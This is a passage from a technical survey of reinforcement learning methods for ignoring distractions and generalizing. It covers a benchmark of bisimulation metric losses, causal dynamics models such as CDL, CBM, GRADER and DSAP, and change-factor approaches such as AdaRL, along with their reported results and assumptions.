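For the tests on unseen distractions, Luo and colleagues used the same 14 tasks with still images or videos as backgrounds, in either grey or colour. The footage came from clips filmed while driving, with 817 for training and 90 for testing. Each training run with video used four or five clips.

All seven methods struggled with new still images. In those tests, each agent had trained with a single background image, so it had never seen the background change. A new background would not affect the exact metric, but a neural network learns to approximate that metric only on the images it has seen.

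Unseen coloured video backgrounds lowered returns much more than unseen grey ones. Even SAC lost little with grey video, so Luo and colleagues questioned whether this popular test requires a metric loss. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive on the unseen backgrounds too.

### Measuring what the encoder ignores

A high return does not prove that an encoder removes noise, since the policy may learn to work around it. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor, which compares two average distances between encodings. Pos is the distance between two observations with the same task state but different noise. Neg is the distance between two observations picked at random from those the policy encounters. The denoising factor is

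$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

Suppose changing the wall behind a cart-pole moves the encoding by 0.5 on average, while two random observations have encodings 2 apart. The denoising factor is then $(2-0.5)/(2+0.5) = 0.6$. If changing the wall also moved the encoding by 2, the factor would be 0. An encoder that ignores the wall completely scores 1, as long as it still distinguishes some states.

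However, an encoder can score 1 and still discard information the agent needs. For example, an encoder that records only the cart's position and drops the pole's angle would score 1, because changing the wall never affects its output. The factor is therefore useful only alongside the return.

The score also depends on the policy, which determines the states that go into both averages. Two agents can therefore score differently because they visit different states, even if they encode states equally well.

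### Training an encoder with the metric loss alone

The isolated setting removes this problem and separates the metric from the other losses. A SAC agent with its own encoder collects data from the environment. A second encoder learns from those data using only the metric loss and does not affect the agent's actions. If the metric needs a dynamics model, the researchers train one on the second encoder's output but block its error from changing that encoder. Every method then learns from data collected by the same kind of agent, so the comparison no longer depends on how well each method explores.

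Luo and colleagues ran this test on six state-based tasks and also trained the second encoder with self-prediction instead of a metric. The metric losses removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor. MICo's factor stayed relatively low, as expected from its theory, because its distance between two views of the same state need not be 0.

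Self-prediction directly penalizes encoding this kind of noise. If a variable takes a new random value at every step, nothing in the current observation predicts the next value. Storing the variable makes the encoder's next output harder to predict, so dropping it lowers the loss. Dropping a predictable video lowers the loss less, so the six-task result may overstate how well self-prediction would replace a metric when the distraction follows a pattern.

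### What explains SimSR's lead?

SimSR's success in the state-based tests may not be due to its metric, because SimSR also uses self-prediction and scales every encoding to length 1. The other encoders in those tests had no such scaling, though normalized DBC did limit the length of its encodings.

Luo and colleagues examined both features on the same six tasks. They stopped self-prediction from training the encoder in a basic version of SimSR and found that self-prediction had been crucial to the method's success. They then added layer normalization to each method's encoder. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the entries of an encoding to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. For example, the first step turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

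With noise of standard deviation 8, layer normalization raised DeepMDP's average return on the six tasks from 364 to 790. SimSR scored 776 without it and 772 with it. DeepMDP has no metric loss, so self-prediction, reward prediction and normalization together were enough to match the best metric method. Normalization raised SAC's return less, from 435 to 546, and DBC's only from 226 to 312.

The image encoders already included normalization, and every method did substantially worse without it. Earlier metric learning papers had generally not tested its effect.

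Neither feature was enough for the harder test, in which a random matrix mixes the state with the noise. Every number the agent receives then blends the two, although the inverse matrix would separate them perfectly. Even with layer normalization, all seven methods did much worse as the noise grew, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

Metric losses also add computation. With image observations, a training update took 1.44 times as long for DeepMDP as for SAC, 1.75 times for SimSR, 2.03 times for DBC and 2.20 times for RAP.

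### Does this refute bisimulation?

The experiments do not contradict the theorem about the exact metric, because all five methods use distances that depend on the current policy instead.

Luo and colleagues show that a policy-dependent metric can fail to remove noise even when the policy is optimal. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives a reward of 1.11 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth about 1, so an optimal policy may take the first action when the wall is white and the second when it is dark. The immediate rewards then differ by 1, so the metric assigns a distance of at least 1 to two views of the same state.

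Training adds a further error, because the metric should describe the current policy but the stored rewards come from earlier policies too.

Some of the low scores may also be due to the benchmark's settings. Luo and colleagues left out the intrinsic rewards and action inference that had helped normalized DBC when rewards were sparse. They ran MICo with smaller networks than its published code uses and without that code's reward scaling. The DBC paper lists learning rates of $10^{-5}$, while the benchmark used $10^{-3}$ for most methods. Most of the tasks involved locomotion, and every agent used SAC, so the ranking may differ with other tasks or algorithms.

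The isolated tests are harder to dismiss because they compare the losses on data from the same kind of agent. They cast doubt on crediting the metric whenever an agent that uses one copes with distractions. An earlier result that Luo and colleagues cite supports this doubt. In a 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues, a simple method with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC on six image tasks with distractions.

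Toso and colleagues (2026) found better results for bisimulation in their planning experiments. Under the strongest colour gradient in the maze, DINO-WM's success rate fell by 40% and that of the domain-randomized version by 22%, while that of the model with a bisimulation encoder did not fall. In block pushing, moving distractors reduced DINO-WM's success rate by 75% and the bisimulation model's by 17%.

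But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the bisimulation loss from that of the special regularizer added to it. Toso and colleagues plotted the encodings of three maze states against three backgrounds. After 50 epochs with a standard regularizer, the bisimulation encoder still separated views of the same state by background. After 40 more epochs with the special regularizer, the views of each state lay closer together. The change could come from the regularizer, the longer training or both.

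## How does a causal dynamics model predict situations it has not seen?

Bisimulation removes variables that do not affect the reward, but the model that predicts the remaining variables is usually still dense. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot in a room with two doors, A and B, and a wall clock. The robot can open either door, and neither door affects the other.

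A dense dynamics model predicts the next angle of door A from the robot's action, the current angles of both doors and the time on the clock. If the robot trained only in the morning, the network has never processed an afternoon time, so its prediction for door A may change in the afternoon even though the time does not affect the door. An agent whose task involves both doors can drop the clock, but a dense model of the remaining variables will still use door B's angle to predict door A's. A causal dynamics model predicts door A's next angle only from its current angle and the action, so unusual values of the other variables cannot change the prediction.

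A causal model also has fewer situations to learn. Ten objects with five possible colours have about 9.8 million colour combinations. If each object's next colour depends on the colours of at most two objects, the model needs to learn only 25 combinations per object, or 250 in all. It can then predict arrangements that never occurred in training. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) proves that such a factored model can need exponentially less data and can generalize to combinations outside the training data. The advantage shrinks over long horizons. If object A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C two steps later, so a long-horizon value function may still depend on almost every object.

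A causal model predicts better than a dense one when familiar values appear in new combinations. But if door A itself is at an angle it never had in training, both models have to extrapolate.

### One test for each arrow

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), the method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, has to find out which arrows belong in the graph. For each pair of variables, it checks whether the current value of variable $i$ helps to predict the next value of variable $j$ when the model already knows the action and all the other current variables. The conditional mutual information measures how much it helps:

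$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of what happened under a model with all the variables, and the denominator is its probability under a model without variable $i$. CDL keeps the arrow if the average log ratio reaches a threshold $\epsilon$.

For example, suppose the robot pushes door A, and an obstacle is in the way half of the time. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the way is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked. A model that knows where the obstacle is gives the more likely outcome a probability of 0.9. Without that variable, it can only give 0.5. The information is

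$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

so the arrow from the obstacle to the door stays. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) Leaving out the clock does not change the prediction, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and CDL removes the arrow.

CDL needs only one test per possible arrow because all arrows run from one time step to the next, whereas invariant causal prediction has to search subsets of the variables. If an earlier event affected both the obstacle and the door, its influence on the door's next angle must pass through the current variables, which the test already accounts for. CDL also works with data from a single environment, but relies on stronger assumptions about what the agent observes.

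The test averages over all the collected data, so it can miss a strong influence that rarely occurs. If the obstacle blocks the door in only 1% of the pushes, the information falls to about 0.017 nats. CDL would then remove the arrow at a threshold of 0.02, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues used for one of their environments.

### Predictors with a mask

CDL trains one network for each next-step variable and uses a mask to control the network's inputs, because training a separate network for every test would take hundreds. The network turns each current variable and the action into a list of numbers, called features. It then takes the largest value at each position across these lists and predicts the next-step variable from the result. To leave out a variable, CDL sets its features to $-\infty$, so they can never be the largest.

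Each network learns to predict from all the inputs, from all but one randomly chosen variable, and from only the parents found so far. CDL uses the first two kinds of prediction to get the probabilities for its tests, which it runs on data set aside from training. The agent plans with the parents-only prediction.

Reg, an earlier method by the same group, learns the mask directly and adds a penalty for every input it uses. The penalty is hard to set because a large one makes the model drop influences that matter only in rare events, while a small one leaves in coincidences from frequent events.

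### Collecting data that reveal missing arrows

A robot that never touches an obstacle cannot learn that obstacles stop its hand. CDL therefore rewards an exploring agent for transitions that the dense model predicts better than the causal one:

$$r_t = \tanh\left(\tau \sum_j \log \frac{\hat p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\hat p(s^j_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{PA}_j)}\right)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_j$ stands for the parents found so far, and $\tau$ sets the scale. Suppose the graph lacks the arrow from an obstacle to the hand. When the hand hits the obstacle, the causal model predicts that the hand will keep moving, while the dense model can predict that it will stop. This disagreement earns the agent a high reward, which encourages it to return to the obstacle.

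In a robot simulation, this reward led to a graph accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 89.1% for choosing the robot's skills at random and 88.9% for a curiosity reward based on prediction error. The curiosity reward led the agent to keep moving a cube, because moving objects are hard to predict, and to neglect the obstacles. The gain over random choices, measured over three runs, is only about six arrows out of 552. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) also links exploration to the graph, using the learned structure to increase the agent's control over its environment. It reports more accurate graphs than Reg in simulated chemical environments.

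### What the assumptions exclude

Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that the test identifies causal arrows under five assumptions:

1. The causal Markov condition and faithfulness hold.
2. The agent observes the complete state, and the dynamics are Markovian.
3. Every variable affects its own next value.
4. No variable affects another within the same time step or backwards in time.
5. Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of each other.

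Redundant sensors violate the assumption that variables do not affect each other within a time step. For example, a robot arm's joint angles determine its hand's position, so a state that contains both breaks the assumption. CDL's test can then fail because a model that leaves out the hand's position can compute it from the angles, and often the reverse is true too. Neither appears necessary, so CDL may remove the arrows from both.

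Images generally violate the assumption that next values are independent. When an object moves by a random amount, all the pixels that show it change together, so knowing one helps predict the others. CDL therefore needs state variables such as positions and angles. For images or partial observations, Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest first learning a small set of separate variables, but they leave this to future work.

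### Variables the agent can control or needs to know about

The finished graph divides the state variables into three groups. Controllable variables, such as the two doors, are those the action affects, directly or through other variables. Action-relevant variables, such as an obstacle in front of a door, are outside the agent's control but influence controllable ones. All others, such as the clock, are action-irrelevant.

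CDL keeps the controllable variables $s^C$ and the action-relevant variables $s^R$. Nothing in these groups depends on the rest, so the smaller state has complete dynamics of its own:

$$P(s^C_{t+1}, s^R_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s^C_{t+1} \mid s^C_t, s^R_t, a_t)\; p(s^R_{t+1} \mid s^R_t)$$

This definition does not include reward, so an agent that has learned to open door A can use the same variables when its task changes to opening door B.

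Like empowerment, however, the abstraction can leave out information that matters only for the reward, such as the clock in a task where the agent must open door A at 1 p.m. to earn the reward. Wang, Xiao and colleagues assume that such tasks are uncommon.

### How accurate were the graphs?

The experiments used two main environments. The chemical environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. The agent changes one object's colour, which can trigger further colour changes according to a hidden graph. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm works at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moves at random and three markers that the arm can't touch.

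The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. Recall is the share of true arrows that CDL found, and precision is the share of arrows found by CDL that were true.

| Environment | Reg accuracy | CDL accuracy | CDL recall | CDL precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider graph | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Chemical, chain graph | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Chemical, full graph | 97.7 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 |
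| Manipulation | 84.4 | 90.2 | 61.2 | 98.0 |

The manipulation state has 23 variables. Counting the action as a possible cause, there are $23 \times 24 = 552$ possible arrows, so an accuracy of 90.2% means about 54 errors. The recall and precision imply that the true graph has about 135 arrows, and that CDL missed about 52 of them and added only one or two false ones. A graph with no arrows would already be about 76% accurate. Most of the missed arrows involve the fixed and randomly moving cubes, which the robot's hand seldom touched.

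These accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers waited until after training to choose the threshold for each run that best matched the true graph, and the true graph would not be known in a new environment. They did the same for Reg.

The chain result is less impressive than it looks. In the chain, an object's new colour depends on its parent's new colour, which is not part of the current state. The true graph from one step to the next therefore has no arrows between the colours of different objects. (These changes within a single step also break CDL's assumptions, although it still recovered the graph between steps.)

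CDL offers no advantage when every object can affect all the others, as in a third environment, where five objects of different weights push each other around a small grid. CDL correctly learned that every possible causal link between the objects exists, so its model is dense.

### Predictions on unseen states

Wang, Xiao and colleagues created unseen states by moving the objects in the chemical environment and the markers in the manipulation environment far outside their training range. They measured how well each model predicted the other variables, which do not depend on those positions. All methods had performed similarly on familiar states. On unseen states, the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90% in some of the more complex environments, while CDL's accuracy barely changed. With the collider graph, CDL predicted 97.3% of the colours correctly on both familiar and unseen states.

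In the chemical environment, the objects' positions were all very close to 0 in training, while the test used positions drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, an extreme shift. Under smaller shifts, a dense graph neural network still did about as well as CDL, at a standard deviation of 100 on the collider graph and 10 on the other two graphs. In the manipulation environment, the dense network failed even under a small shift. One of the three CDL runs there also predicted slightly worse under the shift, having wrongly kept an arrow from a marker in its causal graph.

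The advantage extended to task performance. The agents kept their dynamics models fixed, learned a reward model for new tasks such as lifting the movable cube or stacking it on the fixed one, and planned with both models. CDL learned lifting and stacking with the least data and earned the highest rewards on unseen states. Its advantage in learning speed was smaller on the easier tasks of matching colours and reaching a position.

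All of these tests changed the values of state variables but not the dynamics. The colours followed the same rules wherever the objects were, and the cubes kept the same weight and friction. If the table became more slippery, the causal graph would still have an arrow from the hand to the cube, but the learned function for how the hand moves the cube would be wrong. The agent would have to estimate the changed parameter, which is the purpose of change factors.

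### Keeping only what a task needs

Two years later, in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to fix three weaknesses of CDL. CDL keeps every controllable variable, although many tasks involve only a few. It drops variables that the agent cannot influence but has to obey, such as a traffic light. Its networks also predict contact between objects poorly.

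Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM) applies the same kind of test to the reward. If leaving out a variable makes the reward harder to predict, the variable is a parent of the reward. CBM then follows the dynamics graph backwards from those parents to find all of the reward's causal ancestors, the same variables that MISA looks for. For a car, they include the traffic light if running a red light reduces the reward. The agent has to learn a new reward model for each task but can reuse the dynamics model.

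To handle contact better, CBM uses an implicit dynamics model. The network scores each candidate for the next value and predicts the one with the highest score, instead of calculating the value directly. A cube stays still until the hand reaches it and then suddenly moves. With limited data, an ordinary network tends to smooth over this jump, so it may predict a little movement before contact. An implicit model can give high scores to "still" and "moving" and lower scores to the values in between.

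CDL's test needs probabilities, which scores do not provide directly. CBM trains one scoring model with all the variables and one without the variable under test, and uses the difference between their scores to estimate how much information that variable adds. It also penalizes very sharp peaks in the scores, because these make the estimate unreliable when a variable's next value is almost certain.

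The table compares ordinary (explicit) and implicit models in two robot environments. Abstraction accuracy is the percentage of variables that the method correctly kept or dropped when given the true parents of the reward.

| Measure | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Graph accuracy, blocks | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| Graph accuracy, tool use | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| Abstraction accuracy, picking up a block | 53.2 | 95.7 |
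| Abstraction accuracy, stacking blocks | 59.6 | 95.7 |
| Abstraction accuracy, using a tool to fetch a block | 80.0 | 98.8 |

A three-point gain in the graph made a difference of 19 to 42 points in the abstraction. Because CBM follows arrows back through many steps, one false arrow can bring in an irrelevant variable and all its ancestors.

In the block tasks, Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the values of all irrelevant variables with random noise. Only CBM and an agent that received the correct variables from the start kept about the same success rate. The CDL agent did worse because it had kept other blocks and distractors that it could control but did not need. All agents in this comparison used implicit models, so the difference came from the choice of variables. The test again left the dynamics unchanged.

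### Arrows that exist only in some states

CDL and CBM use one graph for all states. A robot's hand moves a cube only when it touches it, but the graph must include an arrow from hand to cube in every state. The model can therefore still use the hand's position to predict the cube's movement when the hand is far away and its position is irrelevant.

Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate causal graph for each type of situation, such as "touching" or "apart". A discrete latent variable in their dynamics model represents the type of situation and its graph. The model learns these types from data by vector quantization, which assigns each input to the nearest entry in a small learned table. Hwang and colleagues report that this makes predictions more robust to unseen states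 and to coincidences that occur only in certain situations. It may also help with rare influences. An obstacle that matters in 1% of all transitions has a weak effect on average, but a clear effect in the transitions where it is close to the agent's hand.

The model may also assign an unfamiliar state to the wrong type, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues give as a reason for using one fixed graph. They tested Neural Production Systems, an earlier method that chooses a variable's parent according to the current state. In the chemical environment with the collider graph, its accuracy fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unseen ones. But the method allows each variable only one parent, and in this environment one object has many, so the result is not a fair measure of more flexible approaches.

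### Learning the graph while pursuing goals

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal at the start of each episode and earns a reward when the state matches it. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, use a causal dynamics model to reach goals unlike those in training. Their method, GRADER, repeats three steps:

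1. Plan towards a training goal with the current model, act, and store the transitions.
2. Test which current variables and actions influence which next-step variables.
3. Retrain the dynamics model so that it predicts each variable only from its parents.

As the agent plans better, it reaches states that random actions would almost never produce, and so collects the data needed to learn the causal graph. For example, a door opens only if the agent stands next to it with the key, so an agent that acts at random is unlikely to find out what opens it.

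Ding and colleagues tested GRADER on stacking objects, unlocking doors and staging crashes between self-driving cars and pedestrians in a simulator. They ran three tests in each environment. The first used the same kinds of goals as in training. The second removed a coincidence that had held in training, such as the key always being in the same row as the door. The third combined more parts than in training. The table compares GRADER's test reward with that of two variants, one whose graph has every possible arrow and one whose graph was learned from random actions.

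| Test | GRADER | All arrows | Graph from random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, familiar goals | 95.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| Stacking, colour no longer matches shape | 97.6 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Stacking, up to five objects instead of two | 93.7 | 75.7 | 81.4 |
| Unlocking, familiar goals | 64.2 | 63.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlocking, key in any row | 61.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 |
| Unlocking, two doors instead of one | 82.1 | 53.7 | 11.7 |
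| Crash, familiar goals | 91.5 | 69.8 | 13.1 |
| Crash, starting distance varies | 84.3 | 52.6 | 30.2 |
| Crash, two pedestrians instead of one | 84.7 | 42.0 | 14.9 |

In the unlocking task, the dense variant did as well as GRADER on familiar goals but lost most of its reward when the key could be in any row. Random actions were enough to learn a useful graph in the stacking task, but not in the other two tasks.

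A correct graph alone does not solve the tasks. An imitation learning method that received the true graph scored only 32.7 when the key could be in any row. Like CDL, GRADER needs full observation and a state already divided into meaningful variables. Ding and colleagues say its main limitation is that finding the graph becomes more demanding as the number of variables rises.

### Can a graph stand in for a hidden cause?

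*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses a problem that GRADER excludes. It assumes that a hidden variable, such as an object's shape, influences both the current state and the goal. Such a common cause, called a confounder, can create a correlation between state and goal in training that no longer holds when the shape changes.

If the agent could observe the confounder $z$, it could remove its influence by averaging over its values, a method known as backdoor adjustment. DSAP uses the causal graph $G$ of the dynamics as a substitute:

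$$P(s_{ab} \mid do(s)) = \sum_G P(s_{ab} \mid s, G)\, P(G)$$

Here $s_{ab}$ is the abstract state the agent acts on. A network computes it from the observed state and the graph, and the policy also takes the graph as an input. In practice, DSAP averages over a few sampled graphs.

Under its identifiability theorem, data uniquely determine the true graph if the agent observes all state variables and its own actions at all times, and if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. The theorem does not fit the paper's motivation, which involves an object whose shape is hidden. If the shape affects how the object moves, because a sphere rolls and a cube does not, the next state depends on something the agent does not observe, so the theorem does not apply. If the shape has no effect on movement, the theorem can hold, but the graph of the dynamics then contains no information about the shape.

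Even a shape that affects movement may leave the graph unchanged. The hand pushes both spheres and cubes, so the arrows are the same and only the functions they represent differ. And if the data determine a single graph, the sum above has only one term, so DSAP has nothing to average over. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the graph can replace the confounder.

The experiments also test changes other than new state values. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained one robot to lift a cube and tested it with a sphere, and trained another to wipe a table and tested it with more friction. In the stacking test, they changed the blocks' shape and colour and added a block that the robot could not move. The results table shows success rates in percent over ten runs.

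| Method | Lifting a sphere | Wiping with more friction | Stacking changed blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | 77.6 | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| GRADER | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.9 |
| DSAP | 94.6 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4 | 75.6 | 81.3 |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6 | 71.8 | 58.3 |

DSAP's lead is clearest in wiping. In stacking, it leads GRADER by three points, with standard deviations of about 9 to 11 points. The correct graph helped in all three tasks, but DSAP still beat CDL by 21 points in stacking with a wrong graph, so some of its success must come from other parts of the design. DSAP's graph for the manipulation environment was also more accurate than CDL's (93.7% versus 89.9%).

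### Images and demonstrations

These methods all start with a list of state variables. Recent world models that learn from images often divide each image into objects and treat those as the variables. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) uses a pretrained encoder for this step. During training, it hides one object's path from the model, which has to infer it from the movements of the others. If the hidden object is a ball that changes direction, for example, the model has to infer the change from the movement of the object that hit it.

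Hiding an object from the model encourages it to learn interactions, but does not change the recorded scene. If two objects always move together by coincidence, the model can still use one to predict the other. Real interventions could distinguish coincidence from cause, and *Do-JEPA* (2026) builds on that idea in a world model trained from pixels. According to the paper, the model does not recover causal variables or graphs from the images, so CDL's guarantees do not extend to it.

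Demonstrations pose a related problem, because experts choose their actions for reasons that the data may not contain. Jasorsi Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, gives the example of a car that learns to accelerate whenever the car beside it does, although both drivers are responding to a green light. To break such links, Jasorsi Ghosh mixes random actions into the experts' behaviour:

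$$P^\sigma(a \mid s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a)$$

The random choice $\zeta$ ignores the state and the expert's intentions. With $\sigma = 0.2$, one action in five comes from it. In three coordination tasks with two to four agents, more randomness led to more accurate graphs and to better predictions when the agents' behaviour changed.

Models with better graphs therefore also made better predictions, but the graphs were not the reason. Across 1,240 trained models, the correlation disappeared once the analysis controlled for $\sigma$. A model without a graph predicted as well as one with a causal mask when both had the same data. The mask did help when the agents saw only part of the state or when the layout was new, but a wrong mask was worse than none.

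More varied actions may not be enough when a coincidence comes from how the environment is set up. In GRADER's unlocking task, for example, the key was always in the same row as the door during training.

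## How can an agent adapt by estimating only what changed?

If an agent has learned how friction affects sliding in general, it needs only one new number to predict how far a cube will slide on a more slippery table.

### One vector for each environment

The simplest way to estimate only what changed is to give each environment a vector of numbers and train a single dynamics model that takes the vector as an extra input. This approach is called the hidden-parameter MDP. The 2020 hidden-parameter block MDP method of Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues learns the vectors from camera images. During training, the algorithm receives a label showing which environment each image comes from, but no information about what differs physically between environments.

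The model has three parts:

1. An observation encoder turns an image into a latent state $s$.
2. An environment encoder turns the label of environment $i$ into a vector $\theta_i$, which has 100 entries in the image experiments.
3. A shared dynamics model $T$ predicts a normal distribution over the next latent state from $s$, the action $a$ and $\theta_i$.

These parts alone do not guarantee that similar environments get similar vectors, so the method adds a condition:

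$$\|\theta_i - \theta_j\| = \max_{s,a}\, W_2\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a,\theta_i),\, T(\cdot \mid s,a,\theta_j)\big)$$

This applies the idea of a bisimulation metric to environments instead of states. If the largest distance between the two predictions for any state and action is 0.3, the two vectors should also be 0.3 apart. Zhang and colleagues also use this distance to bound how much value a policy loses when it moves to another environment.

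Nobody can check every state and action, so training replaces the maximum with an average over stored transitions. However, the published loss compares a state from one environment with a different, randomly chosen state from the other, so even two environments with identical dynamics would have a positive target distance.

### Tests with four training environments

Zhang and colleagues built five families of tasks from DeepMind Control by varying one physical property in each, such as the mass of the pole in cart-pole or the size of the running cheetah's torso. Each family had eight environments, A to H, ordered by that property. They trained agents on B, C, F and G, then tested interpolation on D and E and extrapolation on A and H.

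In the zero-shot test from images, with ten seeds, the method did better in every family than three multi-task learning methods and DeepMDP trained on the pooled data. All of them did worse on the unseen environments than in training, but the method's lead grew. It also kept its lead when the agent received the previous image instead of the current one 10% of the time, which breaks the block MDP assumption. Using vectors without the distance condition sometimes did not help, as with the cheetah.

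In this test, the model used the average of the four training vectors for every target, so it had no information about which environment it was in. The advantage therefore cannot come from estimating the target's vector. It more likely comes from how the shared model affected the encoder during training.

Two other experiments did test estimation. In one, the researchers kept the dynamics model fixed in a new environment and updated only $\theta$. Predictions over 100 steps improved much faster with the distance condition than without it.

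The other experiment used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. PEARL, one such method, has a network that infers a vector from recent transitions and a policy that takes the vector as input. Zhang and colleagues added their distance loss to that network's training and gave the agent 100 steps to adapt. They used the physical state instead of images because meta-learning from images took too long. The combined method reached a target reward sooner than plain PEARL in cart-pole and one walking task, but the gains in the other environments were small.

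A single vector doesn't show where a change occurred. If both gravity and the camera differ, the same 100 numbers have to describe both changes, and the agent has no indication of which numbers matter for choosing actions.

### Separating the changes by where they act

AdaRL, the 2021 method of Huang and colleagues, adds this information by combining the vector with a causal graph. In environment $k$, it models each state variable $s_i$, the observation $o$ and the reward $r$ as

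$$s_{i,t} = f_i\big(c_i^{s\to s} \odot s_{t-1},\; c_i^{a\to s}\, a_{t-1},\; c_i^{\theta\to s} \odot \theta_k^s,\; \epsilon_{i,t}^s\big)$$

$$o_t = g\big(c^{s\to o} \odot s_t,\; c^{\theta\to o}\,\theta_k^o,\; \epsilon_t^o\big)$$

$$r_t = h\big(c^{s\to r} \odot s_{t-1},\; c^{a\to r}\, a_{t-1},\; c^{\theta\to r}\,\theta_k^r,\; \epsilon_t^r\big)$$

Each $c$ is a mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and each $\epsilon$ is random noise. A zero in a mask removes that input from the function. The functions and masks are the same in every environment, so the change factors $\theta_k^s$ (dynamics), $\theta_k^o$ (observations) and $\theta_k^r$ (rewards) must account for all differences between environments.

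In cart-pole, the equations of motion give these masks, with gravity as the change factor:

| Next value | Position | Cart velocity | Angle | Angular velocity | Push | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart velocity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Angle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Angular velocity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues assume that environments usually differ in only a few of these mechanisms. Stronger gravity eventually changes every image of a falling pole, but it appears in only two equations, as a single number. A model that works directly with the images would have to relearn much more. The assumption is less plausible when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot, where friction, motor delay, lighting and the camera may all differ at once. Each additional factor is another number to estimate from the same small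 sample.

A change factor can also turn an arrow off. Suppose one source environment has a spring that pulls the cart towards the middle of the track. The cart's position then affects its next velocity, so the shared mask must include an arrow from position to velocity. The factor sets that arrow's strength to zero in environments without a spring. But if no source environment has a spring, the mask will lack the arrow, and no value of the factor can add it. In later cart-pole tests in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, AdaRL was among the methods that struggled when a new friction variable and new actions appeared.

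The factors do not have to match physical quantities. If the masses of the cart and pole and the force of the push all double, the doublings cancel in the cart-pole equations and everything moves exactly as before, so the agent has nothing to adapt to. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) builds on this point with a method that learns to treat physical settings as equivalent when they lead to nearly the same behaviour for the task.

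### Which factors does the policy need?

AdaRL works backwards from the reward. It keeps a state variable if the variable

- has an arrow to the next reward, or
- has an arrow to the next value of a variable already kept.

It then keeps a change factor if it alters the reward function or the dynamics of any state variable on the list.

In cart-pole, this rule keeps all four state variables, which MISA's search should also find. Gravity and the cart's mass enter the velocity equations, so the policy needs both. The rule excludes all observation factors, such as the amount of noise in the images, because they affect only the observation and the policy does not need them.

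The agent may still need the noise factor to infer the state. A white speck near the pole may just be noise in a grainy image but could be part of the pole in a clear one. AdaRL's inference network therefore uses the noise level, while the policy receives only the inferred state.

This separation works best when the agent can infer the state accurately. Even agents trained entirely in the target environment scored 4,465 under heavy image noise, about half their score of 8,641 under light noise. When the state is that uncertain, the best policy may depend on the noise level. For example, a cautious push may be safer when the pole's angle is unclear.

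### Learning the factors and the graph together

Huang and colleagues first let an agent act at random in every source environment. For cart-pole, they collected 10,000 trials of 40 steps in each. They then trained a structured sequential autoencoder, a network that compresses sequences of observations into latent states and reconstructs the observations from them. It has these parts:

- A recurrent network reads the images, actions and rewards so far and infers the current latent state. This lets it recover velocities, which a single image does not show.
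- Decoders reconstruct the current image and the reward that follows, and predict the next ones.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state using the masks and change factors. One term of the loss penalizes disagreement between this prediction and the inferred state.

Training adjusts the masks and change factors along with the network's weights. The model receives only each environment's index, not its true gravity, and learns one set of change factors per environment.

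Two kinds of penalty keep the model simple:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_m \lambda_m \|c_m\|_1 + \lambda_\theta \sum_{j,k} |\theta_j - \theta_k|$$

The first sum penalizes every arrow, so an arrow stays in the model only if it improves the predictions by more than its penalty. The second penalizes differences between environments. If a factor doesn't help to explain the data, this penalty shrinks the differences in its values until they are the same in every environment.

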